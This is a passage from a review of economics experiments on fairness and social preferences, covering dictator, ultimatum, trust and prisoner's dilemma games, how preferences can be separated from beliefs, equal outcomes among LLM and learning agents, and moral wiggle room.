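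The payment rule raises another doubt. In *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such experiments, Engelmann and Strobel (2007) point out that each student was paid once as a dictator and once as a recipient. A dictator who cares about equality may see no reason to give if she expects her recipient to keep all the tokens when he is the dictator.

The token problems also cannot separate maximin from inequality aversion, because a dictator can never make both players poorer. Andreoni and Miller therefore gave the 34 students five more decisions with the tokens already divided, where each student chose only a token's value, from 0 to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for herself and 130 for the other player, a maximin dictator chooses 10 cents. For a Fehr-Schmidt dictator, each cent of token value adds 10 − 120α to utility, so she chooses zero if α is above 1/12.

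Eight of the 34 students lowered the value at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other player, but only one ever lowered it to zero. Some students evidently disliked being behind, but hardly any disliked it linearly, as the formula assumes. Two also lowered the value when both players had 50 tokens and there was no gap to close, which Engelmann and Strobel take as a sign of some error.

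### Choices between two allocations

An experimenter can offer a dictator two allocations instead of a budget, and choose them so that two theories predict different choices. Charness and Rabin built 29 games this way and collected 1,697 decisions from 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley. In seven of the games, one person chose the payoffs for both players. The table shows the six different pairs used in those seven games, with the chooser's payoff first. A hundred units were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona. The inequality-averse chooser in the table has α = 0.8 and β = 0.6.

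| First option | Second option | Maximin | Inequality-averse | Total payoff | People who took the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | tie | first | second | 69% |
| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | first | first | second | 48% and 50% |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | second | second | second | 73% |
| (600, 300) | (500, 700) | second | first | second | 33% |
| (200, 800) | (0, 0) | first | second | first | 0% |
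| (800, 0) | (400, 400) | second | second | tie | 22% |

No objective in the table predicts the majority choice in every row, and self-interest fails in the third. The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where the chooser can give up 100 to raise the other player's payoff by 400. Most people did so when it made the payoffs equal, but only a third did so when it put them behind. Someone maximizing the total payoff would have done so in both rows. The second row counts equally against inequality aversion, because about half the choosers gave up 25 even though it put them 375 behind.

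In the fifth row, choosers face the same choice as an ultimatum game responder who gets a low offer, except that nobody made the offer. None of the 36 choosers destroyed the money. The first row is the most favorable test of inequality aversion, because keeping the other player at 400 costs the chooser nothing, and 31% did so. That 31% includes competitive people as well as inequality-averse ones.

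An experimenter can measure a chooser's preference by changing one number in a pair of options until the chooser switches. In their survey, Engelmann and Strobel describe an experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann in which 72 people chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the recipient and £x for both, for every whole x from 0 to 20. A Fehr-Schmidt dictator values the unequal option at 20(1 − β), so one who switches at £8 has a β of 0.6. Sixty-one of the 72 chose consistently, with switching points across the whole range. But a maximin dictator takes the equal option as soon as x is above zero, so her choices on this list match those of someone with a β close to 1.

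Rudolf Kerschbamer's 2015 equality equivalence test avoids this by using two lists. Each compares an equal split with unequal allocations that differ from one another only in the chooser's payoff. The other player gets more than in the equal split in the first list and less in the second.

Suppose the equal split gives each player $10, and the alternatives give the other player $13 in the first list and $7 in the second. In the first list, a self-interested chooser leaves the equal split as soon as she gets more than $10. The Fehr-Schmidt chooser with α = 0.8 needs at least $11.33 because she dislikes being behind, while the Charness-Rabin chooser with σ = 0.3 accepts as little as $8.71 because she values the other player's extra $3. These two agree whenever they are ahead, so both need $14.50 in the second list, and only the first list separates them. A maximin chooser switches at $10 in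 the first list, as a selfish one does, but never leaves the equal split in the second. The experimenter can sort people into types such as altruistic, spiteful and inequality-averse by whether each switching point is above or below $10, without assuming a particular formula for their preferences.

Psychologists more often use the social value orientation slider, which Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf introduced in 2011. The chooser picks a point on each of six lines, such as the line from (100, 50) to (50, 100). The researcher averages the chooser's payoffs and the other player's, subtracts 50 from each average, and converts their ratio into an angle. Higher angles mean more concern for the other player, and an angle between about 22° and 57° counts as prosocial.

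The angle is a convenient measure of how generous someone is, but it is a poor guide to what they are trying to achieve. Someone who always minimizes the gap between the two payoffs scores 37.5°, while someone who always maximizes the total scores 37.1° if she takes the larger share for herself on the one item where every option has the same total. The slider has nine further items for distinguishing these two objectives, and a study that reports only the angle has not distinguished them.

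Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) used many pairs of allocations, some with the chooser ahead and some with the chooser behind, to find out how many kinds of chooser there are. They tested 174 people in Zurich twice, three months apart, and sorted them statistically into types. Roughly half were moderately altruistic and four in ten strongly altruistic. The remaining tenth disliked being behind and otherwise behaved selfishly. The study found no purely selfish type and no type with both of the Fehr-Schmidt penalties.

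### Three players and a dispute over economics students

With two players, helping the poorer one usually also narrows the gap between them. Adding a third player lets the experimenter separate these two objectives. Engelmann and Strobel had 586 students in introductory economics courses in Berlin each choose once among three allocations. In most versions the chooser's own payoff was the same in all three, so self-interest could not explain the choice. The table shows five of the versions, each with 30 students. Payoffs are in German marks, worth about 50 cents each, with the chooser's payoff first.

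| Game | A | B | C | Total payoff | Maximin | Fehr-Schmidt | Chose A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation 1 | (10, 17, 9) | (10, 18, 5) | (10, 19, 1) | A | A | A | 87%, 7%, 7% |
| Taxation 2 | (12, 21, 3) | (12, 17, 4) | (12, 13, 5) | A | C | C | 40%, 17%, 43% |
| Envy | (8, 16, 5) | (8, 13, 3) | (8, 10, 1) | A | A | C | 70%, 27%, 3% |
| Rich | (12, 11, 2) | (12, 8, 3) | (12, 5, 4) | A | C | A | 27%, 20%, 53% |
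| Poor | (4, 14, 5) | (4, 11, 6) | (4, 8, 7) | A | tie | C | 60%, 7%, 33% |

The first taxation game doesn't separate the three objectives because A is best under all of them, and nearly everyone chose it. In the second, A still has the highest total, but C is best under maximin and the Fehr-Schmidt formula, and almost as many students chose A as chose C. In the envy game, the best option under the Fehr-Schmidt formula makes both other players poorer, because this brings the richer one's payoff closer to the chooser's. Only one student in 30 chose it. In the rich game, one option is best under maximin and another is best under the other two objectives, and more than half the students chose the maximin option.

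The poor game gives the cleanest comparison of total payoff with inequality aversion, because the chooser has the lowest payoff and cannot change it. Eighteen students chose A, which maximized the total, and ten minimized inequality. Engelmann and Strobel acknowledge that those ten are a problem for their preferred account too, because a chooser who puts any positive weight on the total, and otherwise cares only about the lowest payoff and her own, should choose A.

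They also pooled the choices in a regression. Inequality aversion appeared to influence choices strongly when they left out the lowest payoff, but it added almost nothing when they included it. The lowest payoff and the total both mattered in that second regression. They concluded that the Fehr-Schmidt formula had predicted choices well in the taxation games because its predictions there matched those of maximin.

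When the chooser's payoff is fixed, somebody who cares about her own money first, and about others only to break ties, will look like a devoted maximizer of the total. Engelmann and Strobel's survey reports that these preferences fitted 60% of the people Fisman, Kariv and Markovits could classify in a later two-player experiment. Engelmann and Strobel had partly guarded against this problem with a version of the envy game that paid the chooser 7 marks for A, 8 for B and 9 for C. Somebody motivated by either self-interest or inequality aversion would have chosen C, yet 77% took A, giving up 2 marks.

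In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) objected to the choice of participants. They argued that students of economics and business had chosen a field that values efficiency (a high total payoff) and had learned in their first semester that efficiency was desirable. They repeated two of the games with a wider group and published their comment in the *American Economic Review* in 2006. According to Engelmann and Strobel, the economics students in the new sample chose the highest total even more often than the Berlin students had, and the other participants chose the least unequal allocation significantly more often. In the first version of their reply, Fehr and colleagues wrote that the original result "relies on" a strong subject-pool effect. In a later version, they described the results as "partly based on" one.

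Engelmann and Strobel answered that their students were in the second or third week of their courses, too early for teaching to have changed them. This rules out indoctrination as an explanation, but not self-selection. They also cited Charness and Rabin's sessions at Berkeley, where participants came from a broad range of disciplines and the results still favoured concern for the total payoff and the poorest over inequality aversion.

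A later experiment by Kamas and Preston used ten three-player games of the same kind and found inequality aversion in 20% of economics majors and 35% of students outside economics and business. But the economics majors were mostly men, and inequality aversion differed more by sex than by field, with 38% of women and 10% of men inequality-averse. According to Engelmann and Strobel's survey, gender apparently accounts for most of the difference between fields. If so, Fehr and colleagues were right that the sample mattered but may have been wrong about why.

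The dispute is therefore mainly about how common each objective is. The menus separate total payoff from inequality aversion whoever takes part, but a sample of 30 first-year economics students can't show how common each objective is among other people. The menus also can't test for a specific preference for equal splits, because none of the allocations in the table is equal. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that perfect equality may have a special appeal. Participants in Berlin who were drawn to it, but didn't care whether a gap was 7 or 9, would not have revealed that preference through their choices.

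### Changing one property at a time

Comparing several objectives on one menu shows which fits best, but even the best may fit badly. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, instead built menus on which every objective in a class implies the same choice. In their first experiment, both players started with $10 and the experimenters tripled any gift. Any gift therefore left the dictator with less than the recipient, so an inequality-averse dictator should give nothing, whatever her α and β, but 19 of the 30 dictators gave something.

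They then used four-player games to test the two parts of the rival account, concern for the total and concern for the poorest. In one menu the dictator's payoff and the lowest payoff stayed constant while the total varied, and only 5 of 33 dictators chose the highest total. In another, the dictator's payoff and the total stayed constant while the lowest payoff varied, and 2 of 32 chose the highest minimum. These results are weaker evidence against the rival account than they look beside the Berlin results, because in both menus the option it predicted was very costly for the second-poorest player. The dictators may well have cared about poorer people in general, which neither the total nor the minimum measures.

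Adding players to a game introduces new possible objectives as well as new ways to test for them. *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* (2016) argues that three-player games still confound concern about the gap between oneself and others with concern about the gap between the others. Its two experiments, with 148 and 305 participants, added four-player games, and a search algorithm chose the payoffs to estimate the weights in one model as precisely as possible. The paper states explicitly that this goal differs from telling rival models apart, and menus that are excellent for estimating weights can be useless for comparing models. It also criticizes menus that fix the chooser's own payoff, because choices that cost her nothing cannot show how much she would pay for the outcome she wants.

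The opposite design holds every allocation constant and changes only how the players reach it. In *Fairness in bargaining* (Bereby-Meyer and Niederle, 2005), 90 people played three-player games in which a proposer divided $10 and a responder could refuse the division. In one kind of game, the proposer divided the money between herself and the responder, and if the responder refused, the third player received a payment. In the other, the proposer divided the money between the responder and the third player, and if the responder refused, the proposer received the payment.

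Suppose the responder is offered $2 and the payment is $10. In both games, accepting gives her $2, one of the other players $8 and the other nothing. Refusing gives her nothing and one of the others $10. The allocations differ only in which of the other two players gets which amount, so an objective that treats those two alike predicts the same answer in both games. But responders refused low offers more often when the payment went to the third player than when it went to the proposer. No weighted combination of self-interest, maximin, total payoff and inequality aversion predicts this difference, because none of them distinguishes the player who made the offer from the one who only stood to gain from it.

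## Ruling out strategic incentives and the rules of the game

A selfish proposer in an ultimatum game may offer half because she expects the responder to reject anything lower. Her offer therefore depends on her beliefs as well as her objective.

Suppose a proposer cares only about her own money and has $10 to divide. She thinks the responder will accept $3 with probability 0.7, $4 with probability 0.9 and $5 for certain, and will refuse anything below $3. Offering $3 earns her $4.90 on average (0.7 × $7), offering $4 earns $5.40 and offering $5 earns $5, so she offers $4. If she instead thinks the responder will accept $4 with probability 0.8, that offer earns $4.80 on average, so she offers $5 even though her objective is the same. In general, she prefers an even split to a smaller offer of g dollars whenever she thinks the probability of acceptance is below 5/(10 − g), which is about 0.83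 for $4 and 0.71 for $3.

### Taking away the veto

An experimenter can make these guesses irrelevant by removing the responder's veto, which turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the two games to test whether fairness alone could explain proposers' offers. If it could, proposers would offer as much to someone who couldn't refuse. Some participants divided $5 or $10 in real money, and others played for no money.

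The dictator and ultimatum games had significantly different outcomes when players divided real money, whether the amount was $5 or $10. Dictators gave about 20% on average, whereas ultimatum offers average about 40% across experiments. The ultimatum results did not replicate when nobody was paid, so offers of imaginary money are a poor basis for comparing the two games.

The effects of altruism and fear of rejection on an ultimatum offer don't simply add up. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, explains the standard reading of the gap, in which they do: the dictator game shows how much of the offer comes from altruism, and the rest comes from fear of rejection. An average offer of 40% would then be half altruism and half fear. The table shows the problem with adding the motives, using three proposers with $10. Two of them have Fehr-Schmidt preferences, with different penalties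 β for being ahead. The three middle columns give the chances of acceptance the proposer expects for offers of $3, $4 and $5. She expects the responder to refuse anything lower.

| Proposer | 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.7, 0.8, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | No veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | $4 | $5 | $3 | $0 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, β = 0.3 | $5 | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, β = 0.6 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The proposer with β = 0.3 and the beliefs in the first column offers $5 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. If we subtracted the dictator offer from the ultimatum offer, we would attribute all $5 to fear of rejection. But a self-interested proposer with the same beliefs offers only $4. The first proposer offers the extra dollar because she dislikes being ahead. This dislike is too weak to make her give anything in the dictator game, but it raises her offer when a low offer also risks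 rejection.

The comparison isolates the average effect of the veto on offers. It also supports Forsythe and colleagues' conclusion that fairness alone cannot explain proposers' offers, though fairness may still be one of several motives. It can't show how much of an individual's offer is due to the veto, especially when each person plays only one of the games. And it doesn't show that dictators give out of altruism, since they may also care about how they look to others.

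### Why offers cannot separate preferences from beliefs

In the three ultimatum columns of the table, an offer of $4 appears twice and an offer of $5 six times. An analyst who sees only the offer can't tell which row or column it came from. *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (Manski, 2002) raised this problem for games of proposal and response in general. *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings* (Castillo, Cross and Freer) restates Manski's point that choices in such games cannot identify people's decision rules separately from their beliefs.

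The reason is that the two enter the proposer's decision as a product. If she scores a refusal at 0, she picks the offer g with the highest value of

q(g) × U(10 − g, g)

where q(g) is her estimate of the chance that the responder will accept. Her choice reveals which product is largest and nothing about its two factors. Take any utility function that gives the observed offer a score above 0. It fits the choice if she expects the responder to refuse every other offer. More data of the same kind don't help, because her beliefs may differ from one sum of money to the next.

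Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which here means that proposers know the true acceptance rates. But those rates depend on what responders want. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that if the experiment is meant to find out what kinds of people there are, this assumption implies that the participants already know the answer.

The same difficulty affects the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $3 each, mutual defection pays $2 each, and a lone defector gets $4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Both players value the other's money half as much as their own, so each has the utility U = x + 0.5y. If the other player cooperates, a player's utility is 4.5 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If the other player defects, it is 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. She therefore cooperates only if she thinks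 the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. The players can end at (3, 3) or at (2, 2), depending on what they expect of each other.

In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) proves that this can happen even when players know only their own altruism and share correct beliefs about how altruistic people are in general. The condition is that cooperating with a defector costs a player more than she could gain by defecting on a cooperator, as in the example ($2 versus $1). Defection in such a game is therefore weak evidence of selfishness, while cooperation is better evidence of a motive other than selfishness, provided that the players meet only once and understand the payoffs.

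### Measuring beliefs

The most direct response is to ask players what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) used players' stated beliefs to estimate their preferences. *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2010) later compared what an analyst could learn with and without asking players for their beliefs.

In their version of the trust game, 38 pairs of players started with $6 each. The sender either kept her $6 or invested all of it, in which case the responder received double. The responder could then return any amount, even to a sender who had invested nothing. Twenty-four senders invested. Those who didn't put the chance of getting nothing back if they invested at 48.3%, compared with 24.6% among those who did. Part of the difference in behaviour could therefore reflect different expectations rather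 than different objectives.

To separate the two, Bellemare and colleagues assumed that a sender invests if

b × (expected gain in dollars) + θ + noise > 0

Here b is the value of a dollar to the sender, and θ is whatever she gains from investing apart from the money she expects back, such as satisfaction at making the other player better off. Estimates based on the senders' stated beliefs are 0.117 for b and 0.569 for θ, which makes investing worth about an extra $4.86 to a sender. The dollar figure is rough because b has a standard error of 0.065. It also doesn't identify the source of the satisfaction, since altruism and a desire for a larger total would both raise θ.

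A sender asked about her beliefs after investing may claim to expect a good return in order to justify her choice. Bellemare and colleagues checked for this by assigning about a third of the participants to state beliefs without making any decision, and found no significant difference between their beliefs and the senders'. Asking before the game can also cause problems, since Rutström and Wilcox found in 2009 that such questions can seriously affect how people play.

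### Accepting bounds

An analyst who doesn't know the beliefs can still work out which preferences are compatible with every belief the rules allow. A sender in the same game could expect anything from a gain of $12, if she would get back all $18 by investing and nothing by keeping her money, to a loss of $12. The share of senders who invest must then satisfy

Φ(θ − 12b) ≤ share investing ≤ Φ(θ + 12b)

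where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since 63% invested, θ must lie within 12b of 0.34. At the estimated value of b, that allows anything from −1.07 to 1.74, so an analyst with only these bounds couldn't tell whether senders liked or disliked investing for its own sake.

Suppose senders also expect a responder to return at least as much after an investment as without one. The largest possible loss is then $6, and the upper limit on θ falls to 1.04, but the range still includes zero. Even assuming rational expectations leaves a line of possible pairs of b and θ, because if everyone expects the same return, the data don't show how senders respond to a better one.

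The bounds are still useful as a check. The estimate from stated beliefs fell inside the second range. If it had fallen outside, at least one of the assumptions would have been wrong. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* likewise reports that proposal-response experiments can place informative bounds on the mix of decision makers, though in general they do not identify it.

### Restricting preferences and beliefs weakly

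Castillo and colleagues restrict both factors a little instead of fixing either. They assume that a player welcomes any change that raises both payoffs, as long as her own rises by at least as much as the other player's. A responder who accepts $3 when the proposer gets $7 must then also accept $5 when the proposer gets $8. They also assume that proposers know this about responders and consider an offer at least as likely to be accepted as any other offer that every responder likes less.

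These assumptions make the proposer's choices testable. Giving both players an extra dollar makes the allocation better for the proposer and no less likely to succeed, so she always wants more for both. Her choices from a range of budgets should then satisfy GARP, the consistency condition that Andreoni and Miller applied to dictators.

In an experiment with 83 people who played both roles, 69 never violated GARP as proposers, and nine of the other 14 violated it only by an arbitrarily small amount. As responders, 54 were fully consistent with the assumptions, and 90% of all responders were inconsistent in at most 5% of their decisions. When Castillo and colleagues asked about beliefs, 81% of participants expected responders to behave as the theory assumes, compared with 75% when participants had a financial incentive to answer accurately.

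A proposer who passes the test ranks offers consistently, but that ranking already takes into account the chance of acceptance. Both a selfish proposer who fears rejection and one who wants equality can therefore pass. Responders' choices are better evidence of their objectives, because responders don't have to predict anyone else's reaction. Thirty-one people accepted every offer, as a self-interested player would, while 41 refused at least one offer per game on average.

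Another approach is to isolate the effect of beliefs. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, propose keeping one player's payoffs the same across several games while varying the other player's. If the first player's choices change, her beliefs about the other player must have changed.

Suppose the first player chooses an action 50%, 73% and 88% of the time in three such games. The log-odds of her choice are then 0, 1 and 2. In the standard model of noisy choice, the log-odds rise linearly with her belief, so her belief changed by the same amount from the first game to the second as from the second to the third. If the actual frequency of the other players' choices rose in unequal steps, from 20% to 40% to 90%, her beliefs can't have been accurate in all three games. With this kind of test, Aguirregabiria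 and Xie found that players' beliefs were accurate in one game of pure conflict. In a coordination game, players overestimated how often others would coordinate when coordination was difficult and underestimated it when coordination was easy.

However, the method assumes that players care only about their own money. Changing the other player's payoffs also changes the inequality between the players, so an inequality-averse player might act differently even if her beliefs stay the same. This makes the method poorly suited to games in which an analyst wants to detect a concern for fairness.

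### Equality that comes from the rules

A player might choose a fair split for selfish, strategic reasons. In some games, players can end up with equal payoffs without anyone choosing a split.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Both agents in a pair ran on the same commercial language model. The payoffs were penalties, which the agents were told to minimize. In the basic version, each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10.

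Ten rounds of mutual cooperation leave each agent with a total penalty of 20, and ten rounds of mutual defection leave each with 60. If the agents take turns exploiting each other, each ends with 50. In all three cases the agents end with equal penalties, although they behaved very differently.

The reason is that two agents who make the same move always get the same payoff. A gap can open only in a round where one cooperates and the other defects. Let d be the share of rounds in which the first agent exploits the second, and e the share in which the second exploits the first. If each such round counts as a gap of 1, the average gap over the game is

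|d − e| = (d + e) − 2 × min(d, e)

The first term on the right is the total amount of one-sided exploitation, and the second subtracts the part that cancels out because it went both ways. If the first agent exploits the second in four of ten rounds and the second retaliates in one, the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The gap also equals the difference between how often the two agents cooperated, since rounds in which both cooperate add equally to both counts.

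This identity held exactly across 12,000 pairs from six models, as it must. The gap was zero in 31.9% of pairs, and its size correlated at 0.901 with total one-sided exploitation. Two agents who chose each move by flipping a fair coin would finish level in 17.6% of ten-round games, so a substantial share of equal outcomes can be explained without fairness. Agents that always make the same move raise the share further. In 28.5% of cases an agent cooperated in every round, and in 11.1% it never cooperated.

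Han and colleagues conclude that inequality within a pair measures a failure to coordinate rather than a preference about distribution. This slightly overstates what the identity shows, because the identity holds whatever the agents want, and an agent that disliked inequality could reduce it by trying to match its partner's moves. Equal payoffs in this game therefore aren't evidence for or against a concern for equality.

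Considering the total payoff as well as the gap between players' payoffs distinguishes mutual cooperation from mutual defection. Han and colleagues found a V-shaped pattern in which equality was high among the pairs that did worst and best, and lower among those in between. A study that reported only the gap would give pairs at both ends the same fairness score.

The same thing happens in the public goods game. Every player gets the same amount from the pool, so payoffs differ only when contributions differ. Payoffs are equal whether everyone contributes nothing or everyone contributes everything.

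### Fair outcomes among selfish agents

Even when agents influence how equal the outcome is, they may produce fairness while pursuing only their own payoffs. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2019) models agents who can change the game they are playing. The model covers all 144 games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst. At each step, the player in control may move to a neighbouring game, where the only difference is that two adjacent outcomes in one player's ranking are swapped.

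The self-interested player in this model wants a game whose only stable outcome is her favourite. An outcome is stable if neither player can do better by switching alone. She doesn't care what the other player gets, yet half of the games where she stops are "win-win" games, in which both players have the same favourite outcome, compared with a quarter of all games.

The extra fairness comes from the player's preference for stability, because an outcome is more likely to be stable if the other player likes it too. A player's favourite outcome is stable only if the other player wouldn't switch away from it. This is true in 72 of the 144 games, including all 36 win-win games, because nobody switches away from their own favourite. Of those 72 games, 54 have no other stable outcome, and 27 of these are win-win.

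None of the final games were win-win when Frey and Atkisson gave players an added preference for being further ahead, and all of them were when players had a preference for a higher combined payoff. The effect depends on having only two players. With six, fewer than one game in a billion is win-win, and as players are added, the share falls even faster among the games where selfish players stop. A win-win game can also be unequal in money, since both players may get their favourite outcome when one receives $100 and the other $1.

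Learning can also lead selfish agents to equal splits. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, simulated two players in a repeated ultimatum game who learn by trial and error. The proposer offers 30%, 50% or 80% of the money, and the responder sets one of the same three figures as the least she will accept. Each player keeps a score for every action, given what happened in the previous round, and updates it after using that action:

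new score = (1 − k) × old score + k × (payoff + γ × best score available next)

The learning rate k controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ controls how much future payoffs count. The players' only reward is their own money. They nearly always take the highest-scoring action and experiment 1% of the time.

Players who learned slowly and gave the future a lot of weight mostly settled on 50%. First, they abandoned the combinations that led to refusals. Then responders who had been accepting 30% began to demand half, because getting half in later rounds would be worth more than the money they lost by refusing. When the proposer gave in, both players kept to the even split from then on; otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 30%. The even split became less common as the low offer rose. It accounted for nearly all play when the low offer was 10%, about 80% when it was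 25%, and roughly half when it was 45%. Getting half instead of the low offer gains a responder 40 points in the first case and only 5 in the last.

When players learned quickly or gave the future little weight, they typically settled on the low offer. This is what we would expect if equality was a byproduct, because a player who valued an even split for its own sake would want one in the current round regardless of what came later. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that patience and slow learning also favoured fairness among learners arranged on a grid.

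Zheng and colleagues conclude that people's own learning is enough to explain how fairness emerges, but their simulation shows only that it could be, under conditions very different from those of most experiments. The simulated players had 100 million rounds to learn, whereas people make generous offers to strangers they will meet only once. The menu of offers may also have favored equal splits, since 50% was the only option between a low offer and a very generous one. If 40% had been an option, players might have settled there.

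A later simulation, in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), added a fairness reward to the same kind of learner. Players received it whenever their payoffs were equal, and a weight ω between 0 and 1 set how much it mattered. With ω at 0, about 85% of offers were already even splits, and behaviour was much the same at 0.2. The share approached 100% as the weight and the reward rose. An observer who saw mostly even splits would therefore have little basis for judging whether the players had a fairness reward.

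A responder trained to value fairness could be more willing to accept an unfair offer than one trained only on money. Without the fairness reward, most responders demanded half. At a moderate weight on fairness, most were willing to accept 30%, because proposers had stopped making low offers and responders no longer needed to guard against them. At a higher weight, responders went back to demanding half. When fairness was the only reward, they demanded 30%, 50% and 80% about equally often, since even a refusal leaves both players with the same amount.

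### Checks to run

An experimenter can keep the proposer's beliefs about the responder from affecting her offer by having a computer accept or refuse offers with announced probabilities, while a real person still receives the responder's share. Suppose the computer always accepts $5, accepts $4 with probability q and refuses everything else. For a Fehr-Schmidt proposer, offering $4 has expected utility q(6 − 2β) and offering $5 has utility 5, so she switches to $5 once q falls below 5/(6 − 2β). That threshold is 83% for a self-interested proposer and 93% for one with β = 0.3. Anyone with β above 1/2 offers $5 at any q. The experimenter can therefore measure her preference by lowering q step by step, without assuming anything about what she expects from other people.

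A selfish proposer who dislikes risk could still look inequality-averse. If she values money at its square root, she switches to $5 once q falls below 91%, which an analyst would read as β = 0.26. The experimenter can detect this by giving the same person a choice between $5 for certain and a chance q of $6, with no recipient involved. If she switches at the same point in both tasks, her attitude to risk alone can explain her offers.

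In repeated games, the experimenter should also remove any incentive to influence future rounds. For people, that means playing one round with a stranger. For a learning agent, it means retraining with the discount factor γ set to 0 and testing the trained agent on low offers it no longer receives, since an agent may keep a habit after the reason for it has gone. Adding offers of 40% and 45% to the menu would show whether the agent favored equality or the nearest available compromise.

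When identical moves guarantee identical payoffs, the experimenter can break the symmetry. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Giving the first player an extra $2 in every outcome doesn't change what either player can gain by switching moves, so selfish players should play as before. But after ten rounds of identical moves, the first player now finishes $20 ahead.

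If both players had been defecting, the first can close that gap by cooperating in four rounds. Each of those rounds costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $5, so a Fehr-Schmidt player who cares about the final totals should cooperate if her β is above 1/5. With language models, the experimenter also needs a version in which both players get the extra $2, because Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number could change how often models cooperated.

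## Ruling out concern for appearances and felt obligation

A player has no strategic reason to share when the responder cannot veto the split and there are no future rounds. A dictator who gives half under these conditions may still not care how much the other player ends up with. She may want to look fair to someone else or to feel fair herself, or she may be obeying a norm, a shared rule about what people in her position ought to do.

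Suppose she must choose between (6, 1) and (5, 5). An inequality-averse dictator with Fehr and Schmidt's formula shares if β is above 1/5, because sharing costs her $1 and closes a gap of $5. A dictator who wants to look fair shares if the recipient's good opinion is worth more than $1 to her, and one who wants to feel fair shares if she would pay more than $1 to avoid the guilt. For a dictator who follows norms, we can write

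U = x + γN(a)

where x is her own payoff, N(a) is how appropriate people consider the action a, and γ is how much she cares about that. If sharing scores 1 and keeping scores −1, she shares whenever γ is above 1/2. All four dictators produce (5, 5).

They behave differently when the experimenter leaves the allocations alone and changes what people can see, know or approve of.

| Reason for sharing | Nobody can learn what she chose | She can avoid learning the recipient's payoff | People come to approve of keeping |
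|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | shares | finds out, then shares if it helps | shares |
| Looking fair | keeps | stays ignorant and keeps | keeps |
| Feeling fair | shares | stays ignorant and keeps | depends on whether she agrees |
| Obeying a norm | shares, if the norm covers private acts | depends on the norm | keeps |

### The option not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had 19 dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Of these dictators, 74% chose B. For other dictators, A still paid the dictator $6 and B $5, but a coin flip had determined whether the recipient would get $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse. The recipient's payoffs were hidden, but a dictator could click a button to see them for free.

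*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% of dictators did not click, and that 86% of those took the $6. Sixteen dictators were in the version where their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and so had the same two allocations to choose from as in the baseline. Only six of them (37%) chose (5, 5). The percentages imply that eight of the sixteen clicked, including all six who chose (5, 5), and that all eight who didn't click took the $6.

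An inequality-averse dictator should always look. With β = 0.6, taking the $6 without looking is worth 4.2 to her on average, because it produces (6, 1) half the time and (6, 5) the other half. If she looks, she can choose (5, 5) in the first case and (6, 5) in the second, which is worth 5.2 on average. A selfish dictator gets $6 either way and has no reason to look. Spiekermann concludes that preferences over distributions alone can't explain the result.

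That conclusion assumes that dictators don't mind clicking. For a Fehr-Schmidt dictator who would share in the baseline, looking is worth 2.5β − 0.5 dollars, which is $1 at β = 0.6 but only 5 cents at β = 0.22. A small dislike of clicking could therefore stop someone from looking if they were barely willing to share.

Dana and colleagues tried two other ways of weakening the link between a dictator's choice and the outcome. In one, if the dictator hadn't chosen by a random moment within the ten seconds allowed, a computer chose for her at random. A recipient who got $1 couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had made the choice. About 45% of the dictators who acted in time chose the fair option.

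In the other version, two dictators decided at once, and the recipient got $1 only if both chose the selfish option. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) compares this to a situation where two people are sinful only if both sin. The share of dictators choosing the fair option fell to 35%, but this is a weaker test of concern for appearances than it seems. Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages the penalty for being ahead over all the other players, and a dictator at (6, 6, 1) is ahead of only one of the other two. She therefore needs a β above 0.4 to prefer (5, 5, 5), twice the threshold in the baseline. A dictator with a β between 0.2 and 0.4 would switch from the fair option to the selfish one even if she didn't care about appearances.

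Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, object to the two-dictator version on different grounds. They point out that when the recipient gets $1, she knows both dictators chose selfishly, so neither has an excuse. They attribute the result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when someone else could.

### Do people still avoid knowing?

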